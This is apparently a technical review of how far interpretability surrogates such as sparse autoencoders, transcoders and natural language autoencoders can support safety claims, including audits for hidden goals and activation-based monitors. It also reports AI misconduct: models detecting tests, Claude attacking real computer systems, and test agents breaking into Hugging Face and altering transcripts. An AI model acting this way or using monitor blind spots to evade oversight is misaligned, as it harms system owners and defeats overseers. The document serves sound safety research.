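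Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge other limits to their evidence. They studied base models, mostly on English text, and judged readability only with automated tests. Their work on cross-layer transcoders and on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, is preliminary.

### Runs can agree on the same error

Two runs with different seeds still share a loss, an architecture and a training text. If one of these biases the fit towards a wrong answer, both runs will tend to reach it. A sparsity penalty that merges "animal" into "dog" will do so with any seed. A CLT refitted to the hand-built Boolean network would probably skip the second layer again.

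A more stable surrogate can also be less accurate. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the features in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were unstable, compared with about 10% in a TopK SAE. But the ReLU SAEs left 14% to 17% of the variance unexplained, while the TopK SAE left 11%.

A shared starting point can also produce agreement. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature's reading direction at a neuron, the share of features that ended with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two transcoders trained this way would largely agree because of where they started. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope release started from the same seed. They suspect this explains an earlier finding that SAEs for neighbouring layers have matching features.

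A useful refit changes whatever might have caused the error. If the suspected cause is the CLT's penalty, the researcher should fit a PLT, because refitting the CLT with new seeds would leave the penalty in place. The researcher should also repeat the whole analysis on the new surrogate, including the interventions. Two surrogates may split a mechanism into different features and still support the same claim about which information the answer depends on.

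### Random baselines

A method's scores mean little if a surrogate that has learned almost nothing scores just as well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B by training SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version kept its writing directions fixed, and another its reading directions. A "soft-frozen" version could change its writing directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

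The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. With JumpReLU, they explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for normal training. In another type of SAE, their automated readability score was 0.88, against 0.90. They also matched or beat ordinary SAEs on a test of changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

The soft-frozen version is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough for learning to supply 36% of its squared length. The two fully frozen versions did clearly worse. They explained about 60% of the variance, and the one with random writing directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. So learning does improve the scores, but they can't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. If small adjustments to random directions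 are nearly good enough, it also isn't surprising that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They didn't test transcoders. A separate audit, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using two of the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. Chanin also found that rerunning the evaluation with a new seed changes the same SAE's scores, so small differences between SAEs may be noise.

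A stricter control is to fit the SAE to a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did this for Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, the automated readability scores and reconstruction errors were similar to those for trained models.

People disagree about how much this counts against SAEs. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result, reports that several interpretability researchers consider it valid but partly due to the automatic labelling method. The commenter adds that SAEs may learn features of the data more than features of the model. Even a random network passes on information about its input words, so an SAE can find readable word features in it. A readable feature may therefore describe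 the text without describing anything the network learned.

Refitting the surrogate with different seeds can expose a failure that readability scores can miss, at least in GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, while automated readability scores could still be high.

### A language model with known neurons

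Synthetic activations have known features but no language, and trained language models have no answer key. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model between the two. It has five layers, writes simple children's stories, and uses MLPs of the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active ones contribute on any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the structure that SAEs and transcoders are designed to find. The neurons are also fairly readable, with an automated score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

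The researchers fitted an SAE and a transcoder to the middle layer, giving both the true number of features (8,192) and the true number active at once (eight). They then found the feature closest to each neuron's output vector and averaged the cosine similarities.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Average cosine with true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

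The transcoder's advantage held across three seeds and several other sparsity settings. This is good evidence that imitating a layer's computation can recover its parts better than rebuilding its output can.

But the transcoder's recovery is only partial. The best of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space already gives a cosine of about 0.24. An average of 0.709 could mean that every feature is about 45 degrees off, or that about 62% of the neurons have perfect matches and the rest do no better than chance. About 3.5% of the model's neurons practically never fire, so no method could learn them from data, but they account for only about 0.03 of the shortfall. The transcoder recovered the neurons' reading directions less well, with an average cosine of 0.564.

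The dictionary's size and sparsity don't explain the gap, because the transcoder has essentially the same form as the layer. Copying the layer's weights would have given the right answer with zero error, a better fit than training found. The trained transcoder's 1% error was small enough to look like success, even though many of its output vectors were wrong.

Comparing the two methods by error alone would also have been misleading. When the researchers varied the number of active features, a transcoder with four active features had an error of 0.024 and a cosine of 0.661. An SAE with 16 had almost the same error, 0.025, but a cosine of only 0.469.

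Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result when they trained a new MLP to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and the same number of neurons (10,240). The copy had an FVU of 0.023 but contained close matches for only 73% of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7, and for 52% at 0.9. A copy an eighth as wide still explained about 85% of the variance but matched fewer than 1% of the neurons. Low error with incomplete recovery is therefore not limited to TopK transcoders or to children's stories.

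### Whether the results carry over

The Sparse Transformer is much simpler than the models researchers want to explain. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina acknowledge that its neurons mostly represent surface patterns and simple storytelling conventions, and that a model this size has little capacity for abstract reasoning. Exactly eight of its neurons contribute on each token. An ordinary MLP has no such limit and may spread one feature over many neurons. If it does, matching single neurons would be the wrong standard.

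Knowing the neurons doesn't settle which circuit produces an answer either. For one prompt, three neurons alone reproduced 96% of the model's probability for the next word, "mirror". Removing those three left about 90% of that probability, so other neurons could support the same answer.

Rankings of methods can change with the details of a testbed. In the synthetic activations that Korznikov and colleagues used to test SAEs, making all the true features equally common raised TopK's recovery from 43% to 99.9%. With that change, BatchTopK, which limits active features per batch instead of per input, recovered only three features. This large difference didn't appear in the seed experiments on GPT-2, where the two methods had almost the same stability and error.

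We can usually learn more from a method's failures on a testbed than from its successes. If it can't find eight clearly separated parts with the correct settings, we have little reason to trust it on a messier network without further evidence. Success shows only that the method can work when its assumptions hold. But some failures may come from the testbed itself, for example if its random directions are more crowded than a real network's features.

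A testbed is most useful when it contains the kind of mechanism the claim is about. The Sparse Transformer test can show whether a surrogate finds the neurons within one layer, but not whether a CLT moves a later step into an earlier layer. Testing that requires a network with a known sequence of steps. To test a claim about two-step reasoning, a researcher could train a small model to reason in two steps, confirm by intervention that it does, and run the same surrogate, pruning and labelling on it. Repeating this with a model that reaches the answer in one step would show how often the method wrongly reports two.

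## Match a safety claim to the evidence

How much a surrogate's faults matter depends on the claim it is used to support, so a surrogate can fail some of the earlier checks and still be good enough. For example, an SAE that misses a fifth of the variance may help researchers find a direction that changes a model's answers, but it can't show that the model has no hidden goal. Safety work mostly involves five kinds of claim.

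| Claim | Most useful checks | What residual error does | What divergence on new inputs does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has this mechanism | Predict the effect of a change, then make the change in the original, with controls | May leave the account incomplete, but doesn't undo an effect seen in the original | Limits the claim to inputs like those tested |
| This mechanism caused this output | Make the change on that exact prompt, and look for backup routes | Can hide other causes if it is large on that prompt | Matters little if the test used the original and that prompt |
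| The model has no mechanism of this kind | Search the residual, attention and rare inputs, and measure how often the search finds planted mechanisms | Leaves room for a mechanism in the missing part | Leaves room for a mechanism that only new inputs activate |
| The model will behave this way in deployment | Test behaviour on inputs like those in deployment, and intervene in several settings | Matters as far as the missing part affects behaviour | Can make the prediction wrong without warning |
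| A monitor built on the surrogate will fire when it should | Test on labelled cases of new kinds, count false alarms, and compare with a monitor that reads the raw activations | Matters if the missing part carries the signal | Can make the monitor miss new kinds of case |

### What caused a particular output

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of three increasingly hard questions. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the questions are whether some activations predict refusal, whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, and whether changing them on one specific prompt would have turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Evidence that answers one question doesn't answer the harder ones.

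An average can hide changes in individual outputs. Suppose switching off a feature moves a model from answering to refusing on 30% of all prompts, and from refusing to answering on another 30%. The overall refusal rate stays the same, but for 60% of the prompts the feature determined whether the model refused.

Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about what would have happened on a given prompt under different conditions are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a network whose weights are available, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the same random seed and change a single internal value. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder, as Joshi and colleagues also stress, because a backup mechanism may take over when a feature is turned off.

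### Presence and absence

An intervention in the original network can confirm that a mechanism is present even if the surrogate that suggested it is poor. When researchers replaced Texas features with California ones in Haiku and it answered "Sacramento", the answer came from Haiku, not from the CLT surrogate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that this makes the check partly independent of the surrogate, although the surrogate still supplied the features.

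A claim of absence covers every direction in the network and every input, including those that the surrogate handles badly. A surrogate that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.1) could still miss thousands of rare features. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

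How little depends on how often the search would succeed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the search never gives a false alarm. If the search would find such a goal 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9} \approx 0.006.$$

If the search would succeed 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. The auditor can't tell from the surrogate's FVU which case applies. The auditor can better estimate the search's success rate by training test models with planted goals and counting how many the search finds, though planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

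Some narrower claims of absence are much easier to test. For example, a researcher can test whether one particular direction affects refusals by removing it from the original network on many prompts and bounding how often the answer changes. This test needs a specific direction to remove, which a claim like "nothing in the model does this" doesn't provide.

### The missing memory circuit

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to show that something is absent. The paper studies software that lets a language model remember facts about a user between conversations. The software calls the model three separate times: "Write" extracts facts from a conversation, "Manage" decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact, and "Read" answers a question from the stored facts.

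Using PLTs for four Qwen-3 models, Mao and colleagues switched off the ten features that recurred most often in each operation's graphs. They compared the resulting change in the next token's probability with the change from switching off random active features in the same layers. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the difference was 0.259 for Manage but only 0.004 for Write and 0.012 for Read, both indistinguishable from zero. In the 4-billion-parameter model, all three differences were large (0.417, 0.697 and 0.374). The team concludes that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them.

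Poor transcoders could also explain the missing circuits. Mao and colleagues say they rule this out because the smallest replacement model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. That is 148 matches out of 150, from one token per prompt and 50 prompts for each of three operations. When they describe the test, they don't say whether the replacement model included the correction terms that make a local replacement model match the original by construction. If it did, the agreement is almost no evidence about the quality of the transcoders. Even if it didn't, the transcoders could have produced the same tokens through a different mechanism.

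The small model's correct answers are a simpler reason to doubt that it lacks these mechanisms. Mao and colleagues traced circuits only on prompts where the model had done the operation correctly, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model also recalled 54% of the facts in the full test. It must have extracted them somehow, which leaves open why the method didn't find the circuit.

It may have been spread over more than ten features. Mao and colleagues give this explanation for their larger models, and support it by showing that removing 100 features instead of ten raises the Write effect in the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.224 to 0.358. They don't report the same test for the smallest model, although its features were scattered over ten layers.

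Another possibility is that attention heads copy the fact from the conversation. They are well suited to this, but the method holds attention patterns fixed and traces only the MLPs.

The choice of which token to measure may also matter. For Manage, the measured token, such as "UPDATE", contains the whole decision. For Write, the prompt ends with "User", so the next token is usually a verb and the fact comes later. In a different memory system, where Write starts with a keyword, the smallest model did show a sizeable effect. The choice of token can't explain the result for Read, whose first token is part of the answer.

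Another experiment supports the conclusion better but can't establish it. Mao and colleagues switched off a much larger set of Write and Read features while the whole system ran. The smallest model's recall barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.6%. But recall in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had the strongest Write circuit of all, fell only from 83.8% to 79.4%. Because the effect was small even in a model known to have the circuit, the near-absence of an effect in the smallest model can't show that its circuit is missing.

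The paper also describes the feature interventions as changes to the replacement model, so even its positive results need confirmation in the original network. Mao and colleagues define "no detectable signal" narrowly, as no detectable contribution within the MLP pathway they traced. Their evidence supports that claim if it also states the ten-feature limit, but it doesn't rule out decomposition quality as an explanation for the missing signal.

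### Monitors can work without a faithful surrogate

In the same study, Mao and colleagues used the features to identify which operation had failed when the system gave a wrong answer. For each failure, they switched off 30 features per operation, one operation at a time, and blamed the operation for which this lowered the answer's probability most. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this method was right in 147 of 193 cases (76.2%), compared with 141 for a language model that read the full record.

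Checking this result doesn't require establishing the mechanism, because the method's accuracy can be measured directly against the labelled failures. A feature that only correlates with failure is enough, as long as the correlation holds. But a lead of six cases could easily be chance, especially since some labels came from a language model that agreed with people 84% of the time. Accuracy also fell to 57.1% in the 4-billion-parameter model and to 68.3% on another benchmark.

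A decline like this can be hard to notice in use if the operator watches only the number of alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest, so it produces about 1,090 alarms, of which 90 are real. If a new kind of attack cuts the detection rate to 50%, the total falls only to about 1,050. To notice the drop, the operator needs fresh labelled cases, and a surrogate with low average error cannot replace them.

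Claims about the model's own behaviour in deployment have a similar problem, since the $3/n$ bound covers only the distribution the test inputs came from. Knowing the mechanism can help developers choose which conditions to vary. If a refusal depends on a feature that responds to the wording of a request, the developer should test the same request in other words and languages.

### What several surrogates agree on

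When surrogates pass every available test but support different claims, a researcher can treat the problem as one of set identification and assert only what all the surrogates support. In the MIT licence example, the PLT and CLT graphs agree only that a late feature promotes "sell". The graphs alone don't establish whether the model recites the licence or follows a grammatical pattern.

Predictions about the same change to the original network are a better basis for comparing surrogates than feature labels or counts, which vary with dictionary size. If three surrogates predict that removing a direction will lower an answer's probability by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, all three predict that the direction matters, but they differ on how much.

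The true identified set may also be wider than 0.3 to 0.6, because a fourth surrogate might pass the same tests and predict no effect. A researcher could look for one by training a surrogate to disagree with the others while keeping its error low, much as Chen and colleagues penalised overlap to find a second circuit in GPT-2.

Agreement between surrogates is weakest as evidence that a mechanism is absent, because they may all miss the same one. If five surrogates each have an independent 90% chance of missing a rare mechanism, all five will miss it 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). If they all miss it for the same reason, such as a loss that hardly rewards rare features, that rises to 90%. Changing the random seed does little to fix a shared cause. Neither PLTs nor CLTs replace attention, so both can miss a mechanism that works through attention patterns.

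### Explanations in plain English

Some newer surrogates describe activations in sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", introduced one such method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model. The "verbalizer" receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The "reconstructor" reads the description and outputs an estimate of the original vector. Training rewards both copies for making that estimate close to the original.

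That reward does not require readable English, so Anthropic's researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The NLAs for three Claude models have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.2 to 0.4, and each reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. In one of their examples, the first half of a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first half is enough to reconstruct the vector, the second half could be false without affecting the score. If the second half does improve the reconstruction,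 it raises the score whether or not it is true.

In an experiment that fits this account, Anthropic's researchers removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. So a false claim can improve the reconstruction if it is related to the text. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most for safety.

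Anthropic's researchers don't treat reconstruction as proof, and they supported each of their case studies with other evidence:

- **Rhymes.** A description at the end of a line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed both versions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended its next line with "mouse" about half the time.
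- **Russian replies.** Descriptions from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.
- **A rigged tool.** Claude ignored a tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The NLA attributed this to a remembered answer, and attribution graphs agreed.
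- **Awareness of tests.** The NLA's measure of whether Claude thinks it is being tested moved as expected when the researchers compared tests with real use, made prompts more realistic, or steered the model towards and away from awareness.

The faulty training data is strong evidence because anyone can inspect it, whatever the activations mean. Šekrst and Geld accept that the awareness tests show a state that distinguishes tests from real use, but they point out that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. Comparing oddly formatted messages from real users with tests that look ordinary could separate the two explanations. A state that represents formatting should be active on the odd messages and inactive on the realistic tests.

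They also argue that independent checks are missing where NLAs would be most useful, such as in detecting hidden goals, because nobody knows the right answer for a production model. That is mostly right, but models with planted goals can help because their goals are known. In one audit of such a model, an AI agent with an NLA found the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, which earlier tools such as SAEs had not made possible. This shows that an NLA can reveal a hidden goal, but not how often NLAs miss one.

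Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it. A researcher could then edit an explanatory claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If it does, the researcher could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the original network's activations and test whether the network behaves as the claim predicts.

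### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Outside researchers often can't see a commercial model's activations, so they study an open model and hope the results carry over. The open model is a weaker surrogate than an SAE or a transcoder because nobody trained it to match the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this substitution works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

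Their method needs only the probabilities that some companies reveal for the most likely tokens. If $z$ is the model's final activation vector and $u_t$ is the output direction for token $t$, then $\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$, where $C$ is the same for every token. Subtracting one answer from another removes $C$:

$$\log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}).$$

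This difference, the *log-odds*, measures how strongly the model favours one answer. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from a prompt and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. They then computed the squared correlation between pairs of models, once for the log-odds and once for these changes. The medians for a set of true-or-false questions about short passages were:

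| Questions included | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on the effect of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, models that give the same answer often differ in which sentences support it. But much of the correlation between their log-odds comes from getting the same questions right. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 3 when the answer is "true" and $-3$ when it is "false", with independent random variation of variance 1. Their squared correlation is $(9/10)^2 = 0.81$ overall and zero within either group. The effect of a sentence is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the shared average cancels. The gap over all questions therefore doesn't mean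 that models' answers always match more closely than their sentence effects.

The size of the change matters too. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects fell to 0.168. Similar internals did not guarantee similar effects either. Average attention patterns were nearly the same across the open models, with a median similarity of 0.904, but they explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much each sentence affected another model's answer.

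An open model can still be useful on some prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts it succeeded 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help predict when it would succeed.

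Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring agreement at the level of the intended explanation. A high score here would support a claim about which sentences GPT-4o relies on. It wouldn't show that a circuit found in Qwen also exists in GPT-4o, because two models can depend on the same sentence but process it differently.

### How developers use this evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to its system card. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is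 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is a sensible use of an imperfect surrogate, because a monitor that catches some extra problems is valuable even if a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Explaining what drove a model's decision requires evidence about the cause of a particular output, and getting that evidence requires access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by the independent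 evaluator METR mentions activations or interpretability. METR's investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test a causal explanation by changing the model's internal values and rerunning it.

### How strict the standard should be

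Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar shift a year before Anthropic's announcement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call their approach "pragmatic interpretability". They work directly on safety problems and judge progress by measurable results on tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites an influential example, Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

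The best argument for this approach is that many uses don't require a faithful surrogate. The NLA that led researchers to faulty training data was useful whether or not it described the activation accurately. Requiring a verified mechanism before anyone acted on the description would only have delayed the discovery. Full explanations also take a lot of work, and current methods may not be able to produce them for large models doing long tasks.

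Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. For example, classifiers built on SAE features can do well on familiar data but fail on new data. Researchers can use a theory of identifiability to decide in advance what to check. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method that relies on that variation can separate them, so a "sentiment" feature may fail when the topic changes. Joshi and colleagues add that some uses require less precise identification than others. A yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a plane can separate the two classes, and steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a single fact requires finding the individual direction.

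In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues also found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how one interprets ordinary words such as "encodes". They counted it as a word that can imply a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, but many researchers use it to mean only that a classifier can read the information. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers use ambiguous language than that their results are false.

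The two positions suit different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Developers can measure a monitor's hit rate on labelled cases and inspect the training data for a suspected fault. They have no such check before release for a claim that a model has no hidden goal, and if that claim is wrong, the first clear evidence may be the harm itself. Šekrst and Geld propose a higher standard of evidence when acting on a wrong explanation would have worse consequences. For exploration, they would accept a description with a known error rate. For an audit, they would require the explanation to pass an intervention test before anyone puts it on the record.
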